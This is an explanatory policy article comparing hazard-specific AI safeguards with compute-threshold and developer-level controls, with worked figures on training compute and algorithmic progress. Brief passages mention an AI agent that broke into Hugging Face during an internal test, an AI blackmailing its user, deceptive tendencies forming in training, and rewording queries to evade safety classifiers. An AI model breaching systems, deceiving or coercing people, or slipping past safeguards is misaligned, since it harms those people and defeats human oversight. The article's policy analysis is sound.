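# Hazard-specific safeguards and general capability controls in AI policy

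## Two kinds of AI rule and how to compare them

Governments and AI companies use two kinds of rule to keep artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. A hazard-specific safeguard is a rule or technical measure aimed at one named harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A general capability control applies because a model or its developer is powerful, whatever harm might follow. Much of the debate over regulating the most advanced AI is about how much to rely on each.

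A classifier that blocks weapons questions is an example of a hazard-specific safeguard. It is a separate model that screens what a user asks a chatbot and what the chatbot answers, and blocks anything in a forbidden category. Someone who asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily gets a refusal. The classifier doesn't affect people who want help with a tax return, but it also misses harms that its builders did not train it to recognise.

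One example of a general control is the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later rescinded. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a company developing a model with more than 10^26 operations of training had to notify the government, report how it protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of the model. The duty applied regardless of the model's intended use.

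A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations performed over the whole training run, though policy papers quite often gloss FLOPs as operations per second, which is a speed. Heim and Koessler note that one Nvidia A100, a processor built for this work, performs about 1.9 x 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, ten thousand such chips would take about a year to perform 10^26 operations.

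### Triggers and duties

Many laws don't fit neatly under either definition because a rule has two parts, a trigger and a duty, and each can fit a different definition. The trigger is the fact that brings a model or developer under the rule, and the duty is what the rule then requires. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) draws the same distinction between a statute's trigger and its substance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier AI bill, describes the design problem as working out "which entities must comply with which obligations".

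American state bills on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) mostly use a general threshold to decide who is covered, then impose duties tied to specific hazards. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six such bills with European, international and company frameworks. The thresholds are often based on training compute, computing cost or revenue. All six bills list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI system commits with minimal human control. Most also list loss of control over the AI itself. California's S.B. 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows this pattern.

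A draft federal bill from the AI company Anthropic combines the two kinds of rule differently. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes fairly broad duties for the largest developers: testing, safety plans, public reports and outside evaluation. The power to block a model is much narrower. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model could foreseeably, and before long, kill or badly hurt over 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to show that the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, so it could not use this power against a model that threatened as many deaths in some other way.

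The AI Kill Switch Act, before the House of Representatives since July 2026, is general in both the systems it covers and the duty it imposes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, where an operator offers them to others, earned that operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The duty is to keep the ability to stop or shut down the system for any reason. However, a broad duty does not help with incidents outside the bill's scope. Two days before the bill's introduction, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began inside an internal test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems on offer to third parties and incidents outside structured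 testing. As worded, the bill would probably not have applied to the breach that prompted it.

A law could instead use a dangerous capability as its trigger, though Ball and Ramakrishnan would allow this only with caution. If a developer comes under the law by discovering that its model can, say, help design a pathogen, it has a reason not to check for that capability. This is a strong argument for a general trigger, even in a law meant only to address bioweapons.

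Congress has not settled on any of these combinations. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for mandatory risk frameworks for frontier developers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what form the effort would take.

### How a catastrophe could happen

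Writers on AI risk commonly distinguish misuse, accidents and loss of control. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a model to help them do harm. In an accident, a model that people rely on fails, with results nobody intended. In loss of control, an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user, and they cannot readily stop it.

Heim and Koessler argue for monitoring general capability because it affects all three risks. A more capable model is more useful to an attacker and more dangerous if it pursues aims of its own. People also use it more widely, so its accidents do more harm. Heim and Koessler add that better models also make fewer mistakes, and nobody has the data to say which effect on accidents is larger.

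A weapons classifier works against misuse but does little about accidents or loss of control. Accidents aren't preceded by a forbidden question that the classifier could detect. On loss of control, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that a tendency to deceive, if one appears, will probably form during training, before the model has any users to screen.

General controls also have blind spots, including inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained to reason at length before answering, and its answers improve when it has more time to think. Training compute therefore captures only part of what such a system can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators stand to lose two abilities they had while capability came mainly from ever larger training runs. They could see who was scaling up by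 tracking chips and electricity, and they could roughly predict what a run would yield.

How a model is released also affects how well these rules work. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama 3.3, whereas OpenAI offered GPT-4 only through its own service. A classifier on the developer's servers screens everyone who uses that service, but someone running a downloaded copy of a model can leave the classifier out. A duty to test or report before release still applies to the developer of an open-weight model, but no duty can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

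### What to regulate: four positions

The oldest position is that law should regulate uses of AI. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm a16z, Perault (2025) compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer, but has no special rules for how hammers are made. He mainly argues that harm happens in use, where existing law already forbids most of it, while rules on development impose costs on start-ups that cannot afford dozens of lawyers. a16z invests in such start-ups, so it has a financial interest in the answer. A later a16z podcast, *How Should AI Be Regulated*, adds that development rules are hard to define, easy to evade and soon out of date.

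Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that users cannot see, let alone fix, a dangerous tendency that came from training, and that a rule on users makes no sense when the worry is an AI system blackmailing its own user. Rules on use can also be burdensome. They think a 2025 Texas bill, H.B. 1709, might have required an employer to write an impact assessment just for posting a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. Even a16z does not propose regulating use alone. Its proposal, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, puts punishing harmful uses first but also lists protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks and a national standard for model transparency.

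Heim and Koessler argue for regulating models. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and developers have little to gain by cutting it to avoid regulation, because that generally makes the model worse. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, since it correlates only loosely with a model's training error, as error does with capability and capability with risk. So they would use a compute threshold only as a first filter, then use tests of the model to decide what safeguards it needs. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written around October 2024, supports the same two-stage design on economic grounds, because without a filter every new model would need expensive testing, and start-ups would suffer most. o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, is a difficult case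 for compute thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that it could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 operations.

They would rather regulate developers. Some of the danger comes from what a firm does, regardless of any single model's properties: how it guards an algorithmic secret, whether it vets staff who could sabotage its safety systems, and what it does with models it never releases. Firms also change more slowly than models. As an example, they suggest that the rules could apply once a firm spends $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

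Bommasani and colleagues are wary of generic developer-level thresholds because small firms can build influential models (their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek) and a test of company size would cover large firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. A trigger based on AI spending would exclude those large firms, but it could still miss a small developer that spends little. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for that situation.

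Some people start from that world and would build society's resilience instead. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made resilience their overarching approach to catastrophic risk in *AI as Normal Technology* and return to it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, both published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their central reason is that keeping dangerous models out of most people's hands depends on a single chokepoint, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Resilience measures such as patching software and screening synthetic DNA orders help whether or not the attacker used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this approach takes many agencies working together, which the American federal government has not been good at. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that society will need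 both resilience and controls on models, because the controls become less feasible as smaller actors learn to train models, are never failsafe, and block good uses along with bad.

The four positions only partly match the two kinds of rule. Rules on models and developers are usually general, at least in what triggers them. Rules on uses are mostly hazard-specific, and so are many resilience measures, since screening DNA orders does not protect a hospital's computer network.

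### Three tests

A rule tracks risk if it is strictest where catastrophe is most likely. It is enforceable if people outside a company can tell whether the rule covers that company and whether the company complied. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI to warn that when companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, very few may conclude that it does. A rule is durable if it keeps working as capabilities grow, methods change and copies of models spread.

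These qualities can conflict. Heim and Koessler observe that the metrics that are easiest to measure tend to be worse proxies for risk. They conclude that crude triggers should carry only light, provisional duties, and that more burdensome duties should wait for better evidence.

Tracking risk can take a simple mathematical form:

remaining risk = sum over hazards of p(1 - c x e)

Here p is the probability that a hazard leads to catastrophe over some period if there is no rule, c is the share of that danger the rule covers, and e is how effective the rule is within that share. Adding up the hazards this way is a fair approximation while the probabilities are small. For a weapons classifier, c shrinks as people turn to open-weight models, and e shrinks as they learn to word their questions so that the classifier misses them. A reporting duty might have a high c but a low e, since a report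 prevents nothing until somebody acts on it. The formula also covers the other two tests, since evasion lowers c and durability depends on how fast c × e falls over the years.

Suppose, for illustration, that biology and cyber each carry a 1% risk and that unlisted hazards together carry 2%. Targeted rules reach 90% of the risk from the two listed hazards and are 70% effective there, so c x e = 0.63. A general rule reaches 80% of all the risk and is 40% effective, so c x e = 0.32.

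| Hazard | No rule | Targeted rules | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1% | 0.37% | 0.68% |
| Cyber | 1% | 0.37% | 0.68% |
| Unlisted | 2% | 2% | 1.36% |
| Total | 4% | 2.74% | 2.72% |

The general rule comes out slightly ahead, although it is only about half as effective as the hazard-specific rules against either listed hazard. The two approaches tie when listed hazards make up 0.32/0.63 of the total, or about 51%, so the general rule does better once unlisted hazards exceed about 49%. This threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If the general rule were 30% effective instead of 40%, unlisted hazards would have to exceed 62%. The two sets of rules can also be used together, which would reduce the remaining risk to 1.86% if they work independently.

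The answer depends on the size of the unlisted share, which nobody can measure directly. Bommasani and colleagues offer incident reporting as a partial remedy. Companies and users report harms after a model is in use, so regulators can learn of threats that nobody had listed and add them to the list. Reporting works best for hazards that give warning through small failures or near misses. A hazard whose first incident is the catastrophe would stay in the bottom row of the table until it happened.

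## Training-compute thresholds and the models they catch

Three training-compute thresholds recur in AI policy. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. Executive Order 14110 set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data, as the AI developer Cohere notes in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). These thresholds can pick out the right models only if someone can count the operations used in training and the count is related to danger.

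### Counting the operations

A dense model uses all of its parameters, or weights, on every piece of text. For such a model, a rough formula does most of the work:

training compute = 6 x parameters x training tokens

Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a large public database of AI models. Its methods page, *Estimation*, explains why training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, a chunk of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. In the forward pass, the model processes the token with about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, takes about twice as many, adding 4. If the developer runs through the same data more than once, the total rises in proportion.

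Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 x (4.05 x 10^11) x (1.56 x 10^13), or 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives the same figure. This is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half the American one.

Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters. For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters, meaning those each token passes through. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model from May 2025, has 37 billion active parameters. According to *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, its main training run covered about 15 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold.

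If a developer doesn't publish these details, Epoch estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their rated speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieve, which is typically 30% to 50% in a large run. At their rated speed, ten thousand A100s would reach 10^26 operations in a year, but in practice they would need two or three years.

When other methods fail, a model's training compute can be estimated from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 x 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, whose true figure is 7.9 x 10^24, an error that would have wrongly put the model above the European threshold. Epoch also warns against using such estimates to study whether compute predicts performance, because the method assumes that it does.

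Developers know how much compute they used, so most of this guesswork is a problem for outsiders. Developers have more trouble determining which operations count. The AI Act's recitals include pre-training (the main run, on a huge body of text), synthetic data generation, and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute when they wrote, and other companies may fine-tune the same model many times, so a regulator who counted it would have to keep measuring. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complains that the rules leave too many of these details open and that developers can exploit the gaps.

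### Why regulators chose compute

Few measures other than compute are available before training starts. A capability test needs a finished model, and a count of users needs a released one. Developers can estimate compute in advance because they plan how long they will need tens of thousands of chips before renting them. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer that expects to cross the threshold can tighten its security before there are any weights to steal.

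Cost also rises with compute. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and a run of 10^26 cost about $70 million. Those figures leave out staff and experiments and assume a fairly low hourly rate. A university lab won't cross either threshold by accident, so a threshold excludes most small developers without a written exemption.

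The most important and most disputed reason for using compute thresholds is that compute correlates with capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, presents evidence from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's training compute and its prediction error. The error falls smoothly as developers add compute, along with data and parameters. Useful abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero at arithmetic, then performance jumped well above chance at around 2 x 10^22 FLOP.

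Some researchers think jumps like this are partly an illusion, because a test that marks answers only as right or wrong hides gradual improvement. According to the article, though, right or wrong is often what matters. People care how often a self-driving car crashes, for example, and a near miss isn't a crash. In either case, a regulator can infer from a compute threshold that a model is probably more capable than earlier ones, but not which new abilities it has, which is most of what the regulator needs to know about catastrophic risk.

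### The case for a first filter

This is why Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to decide only which models get reported and tested. A few precautions, such as protecting the weights, can apply straight away, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler compare this two-stage design to that of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which does a full risk assessment only after finding that a contaminant has passed a set concentration.

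Filtering by training compute leaves far fewer models to review. By mid-2025 Epoch had found 33 models that it believed were over 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that it couldn't rule out, out of more than 3,700 in its database. Many of those 3,700 are old or small, so the comparison somewhat overstates the work saved. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP was far more selective. Of the 33 models, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above it, and Epoch called the Claude estimate speculative. Several of the others had no numerical estimate.

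Setting a compute threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and misses. A false alarm is a harmless model above the threshold, which its developer has to test unnecessarily. A miss is a dangerous model below the threshold, and if the law covers only models above it, nobody has to test that model. Heim and Koessler accept that a low threshold will catch too many models and a high one too few, and that nobody knows enough about the risks at each level of compute to say exactly where the threshold belongs.

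### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who ran Cohere's research lab when she wrote her essay, thinks the uncertainty is bad enough to undermine the approach. None of the policies she reviewed explains why the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but those trends appear far below either threshold, so they don't justify the choice. When she wrote, no deployed model met the American threshold, so regulators were betting that some unknown danger would appear at a scale nobody had reached. She argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

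She also argues that small models keep outperforming much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. She credits cleaner data and better training methods. Cohere, which makes Aya, competes with smaller models and so has some interest in the argument that size is overrated.

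The comparison is a bit unfair, though, because parameters aren't compute. Developers often train small models on far more text, which closes some of the gap in compute. The two sides are also comparing different things. Hooker's examples mostly set a newer model against an older one, while Heim and Koessler's claim is about a developer at a given moment, who can't cut compute without getting a worse model than the same methods would otherwise produce. Both can be true. A filter works in any one year if the biggest models of that year are the most capable, but a number written into law has to work for many years, and Hooker's argument is stronger on that point. She would replace the fixed number with one that moves with each year's models, and combine compute with other measures in an index of risk.

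Cohere's paper adds that a model's risk depends on its capability, where people use it, and how much safety training it has had. Heim and Koessler agree, and add two more factors, the number of capable attackers and how well society can absorb an attack. The disagreement is over whether training compute, a crude proxy for risk, is good enough for an initial screening.

### How well compute predicts capability

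Compute predicts performance across a wide range of models. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, finds that benchmark accuracy rises with compute, although the analysis omits many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because they lack compute estimates. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models, which differ little in method because Meta released them all within eight months. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.5 was on the trend or slightly above it.

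*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 32% of the difference between models to compute, across all the models it covers. Techniques private to one company account for 14% to 34%, depending on the sample, and progress shared across the industry for 3% to 10%. Another 32% to 47% is specific to the individual model and has no clear explanation. Compute is therefore a strong predictor, but about two thirds of the variation comes from other things. Compute should easily separate a hobbyist's model from a frontier one. It probably does much worse among models close to a threshold, where a regulator most needs help, because those models differ little in compute and a good deal in everything else.

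GPT-5 is the most awkward case for compute thresholds. OpenAI had used around 100 times more compute for each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released that February. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

Epoch attributes this to OpenAI moving its effort to post-training, the stage after the main training run. Until recently, most developers spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason at length, which made extra post-training unusually productive. In Epoch's hypothetical example, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training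 could match its performance with only $20 million of pre-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million, roughly a factor of nine. Epoch stresses that this is a rough estimate from limited data and that the saving varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it lacked the computing power for the necessary experiments, and also the time, since Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers were waiting for GPT-5. The dip therefore looks temporary, and Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Even a temporary dip matters under a law that applies to each model separately, because the model that falls below the threshold may be the best one available.

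Epoch's figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested a trigger of $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development, which would have covered OpenAI however much compute GPT-5 used.

The change also weakens Heim and Koessler's case for counting only pre-training. They were right in 2024 that post-training was a small share of total training compute. But Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months, and at that pace the share would not stay small. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that a given amount of compute increases capability more at some stages of training than at others. A regulator who adds up all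 the stages, as the AI Act's recitals suggest, therefore gets a more complete total that is a less clear guide to capability.

### Newsom's veto of S.B. 1047

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a version of this problem a year before GPT-5, when he vetoed S.B. 1047 in September 2024. The bill defined the models it covered by training compute and a cost of over $100 million. Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and asked whether regulation should be based on a system's actual risks instead of its cost and training compute.

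A specialised model, such as one trained on DNA, may need little compute to become dangerous, so a general threshold set for chatbots will miss it. Regulators can deal with this fairly easily by adding a lower threshold for that field, as Executive Order 14110 did for biology, or by leaving such models to separate rules.

Small general-purpose models are harder to catch with a compute threshold. Transformer replied to Newsom that a filter doesn't have to catch everything, because its purpose is to find new dangers early and those will probably appear first in the largest models. Some versions of S.B. 1047 also covered models that matched the capabilities of those above the threshold, a provision Transformer calls a fudge.

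The reply works as long as the largest models gain dangerous capabilities first, because a large model will then have gone through testing, and everyone will have had some warning, by the time a small one can help with a bioweapon. Transformer was confident in 2024 that the largest models come first, and wrote that the frontier language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. It suggested, as an example, a threshold between GPT-4's compute and what people then expected GPT-5 to use. Epoch puts GPT-4 at 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP, and a later Transformer article, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 on the old trend. A regulator who took the advice and chose 10^26 might well have missed GPT-5, which the threshold was meant to catch.

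This has persuaded few people to give up thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues, reporting to Newsom after the veto, called them "often imperfect but necessary" and advised governments to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends compute as a preliminary screen but adds that the screen does not address what happens after training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further and uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. It instead defines frontier AI as systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best.

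That definition would easily have covered GPT-5. But the scores are available only after training, and Heim and Koessler warn that a developer might lower a benchmark score to escape regulation without making the model much less useful. Training compute is harder to reduce without that loss of usefulness.

### Eight models against three thresholds

The table below compares eight models with the three thresholds. The general capability scores are from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For scale, the original GPT-4 from March 2023 scores 125.8. Evo 2 is a model of DNA and ESM3 is a model of proteins. "Unknown" means none of the works named above gives a figure, though the developer may have published one.

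| Model | Training FLOP | Over 10^23? | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? | Evidence of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) | 6 x 10^25 to 6 x 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Index 137.2 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) | Unknown; very likely below GPT-4.5 | Yes | Probably | Unknown | Index 150.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | About 5 x 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Index 147.4 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025, open-weight) | About 3 x 10^24 | Yes | No | No | Index 140.4 |
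| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (DeepSeek, 2025, open-weight) | About 3 x 10^24 | Yes | No | No | Index 141.7 |
| Evo 2 (biology) | Unknown; apparently below 10^25 | Unknown | Apparently not | Apparently not | Unknown |
| ESM3 (biology) | Unknown; apparently below 10^25 | Unknown | Apparently not | Apparently not | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic limits access over its cyber abilities |

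Public estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute vary widely. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 x 10^25, which it labels low-precision. tmychow's claim that the model used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute would put it at about 2 x 10^26, and the LessWrong post implies between 3 and 6 x 10^26. OpenAI presumably knows the figure, but outsiders could not tell from public information whether GPT-4.5 was over the American threshold. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 x 10^26 and describes its training run as the largest it knows of. The "probably" for GPT-5 is based on Epoch's belief that o3 and GPT-4.1, two OpenAI models from earlier in 2025, were both over 10^25.

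GPT-4.5 looks like a false positive, at least by the standards of late 2025. It exceeds the European threshold, and perhaps the American one, yet it scores below both open-weight models, which used between a twentieth and a two-hundredth of its compute. The uncertainty ranges on these scores overlap, so it is safer to treat the open-weight models as about as good as GPT-4.5, not better. Grok 4 exceeds every threshold and was near the top of the index when it was released, so the thresholds correctly caught it.

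Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 are the clearest examples of capable models that a compute threshold misses. Both fall under the European threshold but score about 15 points higher than GPT-4, which crosses it. Both are also open-weight, so their developers can't add a safeguard to every copy later. GPT-5 may fall under the 10^26 threshold, which would be more worrying because it had the highest score on the index when it was released.

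Epoch searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and found none that developers had disclosed, so neither general threshold seems to cover Evo 2 or ESM3. The 10^23 threshold was meant for models like these. By the formula above, a biology model with 10 billion parameters would cross it after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The "Yes" entries for chatbots in the 10^23 column have no legal meaning, because that threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological data.

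These readings all measure general capability. The index doesn't test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power station, and a model could score 150 and still refuse or fail at both. The table therefore can't establish a false alarm or a miss in the strict sense, because that would take dangerous-capability tests of each model. Such tests are more likely to expose false alarms than misses, because only developers above the compute threshold have to run them. Their results will eventually show which models above the threshold are harmless, but a dangerous model below it may go unnoticed until somebody tests it voluntarily or misuses it.

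## Keeping compute thresholds current

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. Developers spend more on training every year, so a threshold that once covered a handful of models comes to cover dozens, many of them unremarkable by then, which wastes regulators' time. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so dangerous models as capable as the ones that first worried legislators can stay below the threshold and go untested. Raising the threshold fixes the first problem but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse.

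### Rising budgets

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that training compute for the biggest models has doubled about every six months, or roughly quadrupled each year. The models in the last section fit this fairly well. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP and Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 x 10^26, which is growth by a factor of 3.9 a year. If compute quadruples every year, the largest training run grows tenfold in about 1.7 years, and the American threshold is only ten times the European one.

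After the leading developers cross a compute threshold, others follow. In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and only two with estimates above 10^26, not yet including Grok 4. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. It also projects that each year will add more models than the year before, so raising the European threshold to 10^26 would keep it current for a few years at most.

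A long list of covered models is a problem only if most of them are harmless. A model with GPT-4's abilities will be as capable in 2028 as it was in 2023, but one more such model will add little risk by then because anyone who wants those abilities will have had them for years. This is a reasonable argument for raising the threshold, provided that no models below it are dangerous.

### Cheaper capability

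Estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls differ by a factor of twenty, partly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, puts the rate at about 3x a year. It examines how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, and finds that the compute needed for a given level of error halved roughly every eight months. A later Epoch AI estimate of about 6x a year uses benchmark scores, which also reflect improvements from post-training. Post-training can make a model much more useful without making it better at predicting text.

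The highest estimate, 16x to 60x a year, comes from Aaron Scher's 2025 LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher estimates how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Followers can copy published methods and train on the leader's outputs, so catching up should take less compute than getting there first.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold in log(10)/log(g) years. The table applies this formula to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

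| Yearly fall | Time until it needs only 10^25 | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 1.1 x 10^25 |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 2.8 x 10^24 |
| 16x | 0.8 years | 3.9 x 10^23 |
| 60x | 0.6 years | 2.8 x 10^22 |

If a regulator learns that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is dangerous, the regulator has between seven months and two years before somebody can build an equally dangerous model below the European threshold.

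The lowest estimate is probably too low for this purpose. DeepSeek-R1-0528 came out 26 months after GPT-4 and used less than a sixth of the compute, at least in its main training run. If it had only matched GPT-4, the compute needed to reach that level would have fallen by about 2.3x a year. But it scores 16 points higher on Epoch's index, so the true rate must have been faster. Catch-up is also the legally relevant measure, because a threshold applies to the compute a developer used, whether it invented its methods or copied them.

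The top estimate is hard to believe for more than a short period, though. If compute requirements fell 60x a year for two years, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take roughly the compute at which early versions of GPT-3 first managed arithmetic. Developers also train with popular benchmarks in mind, so scores may catch up faster than dangerous abilities do.

Even the slower rates make a large difference to the European threshold, which Bertuzzi traces to the technology of late 2023. By mid-2026, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP then would have needed about 6 x 10^23 if the compute required fell by a factor of 3 each year, or about 10^23 if it fell by a factor of 6. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the European Commission's guidelines start to treat models as general-purpose at 10^23 FLOP.

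A regulator would have to lower the threshold by a factor of at least 3 each year to keep covering the same capability, or raise it by a factor of about 4 each year to keep covering only the leading models. At those rates, a threshold of 10^25 would become 1.1 x 10^24 after two years under the first policy and 1.6 x 10^26 under the second, which is about 140 times higher. The choice depends on the hazard. A model that could help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer when better models arrive, so the falling threshold suits that hazard. The rising threshold is better for abilities nobody has foreseen, because they will probably appear first in the leading models.

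### Capability from inference and reinforcement learning

The discussion so far assumes that training compute is the right measure. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that capability was coming from other sources, and Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, quantifies the effect of one of them, inference compute. He cites evidence that using ten times more inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training would. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference compute.

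The example uses a rate from the middle of that range. At the low end, 10,000 times more inference improves performance only as much as about 80 times more pre-training, so the model performs like one trained with 8 x 10^25 operations. The model effectively passes the European threshold at both rates, but it passes the American one only at the middle rate. Ord also notes that the gains often stop after a few orders of magnitude, and that getting past that point takes a lot of research and engineering.

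Cost limits this route less for an attacker than for a business. Someone who steals a model to sell access to it still has to pay for inference on every request, so Ord thinks this kind of theft becomes less attractive. But someone who wants a few good answers about biological or chemical weapons can spend heavily on each one, which makes more models good enough for that purpose. Ord would still keep compute thresholds, because large models also benefit from extra inference and the most capable systems will probably keep using a lot of training compute.

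Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback on the results, is easier to count. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same model from its first large pre-training run onwards, as the law firm Freshfields explains, so later training by the same developer should count towards the total. But that total may be a poor guide to capability. GPT-5 gained a great deal from a shift towards post-training, while Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP to post-train Grok 4, enough on its own to reach the old American threshold, without much apparent improvement.

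### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers capability using relatively little compute. Ord's main example of how much it can transfer is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The program's neural network suggested moves, and a search through thousands of possible continuations found better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the better moves and repeated the cycle. By the end, the network was rated 3,055 without search, which is professional level, and 5,185 with search. Nobody has yet shown publicly that the full cycle works for language models, which Ord takes as a reason for doubt.

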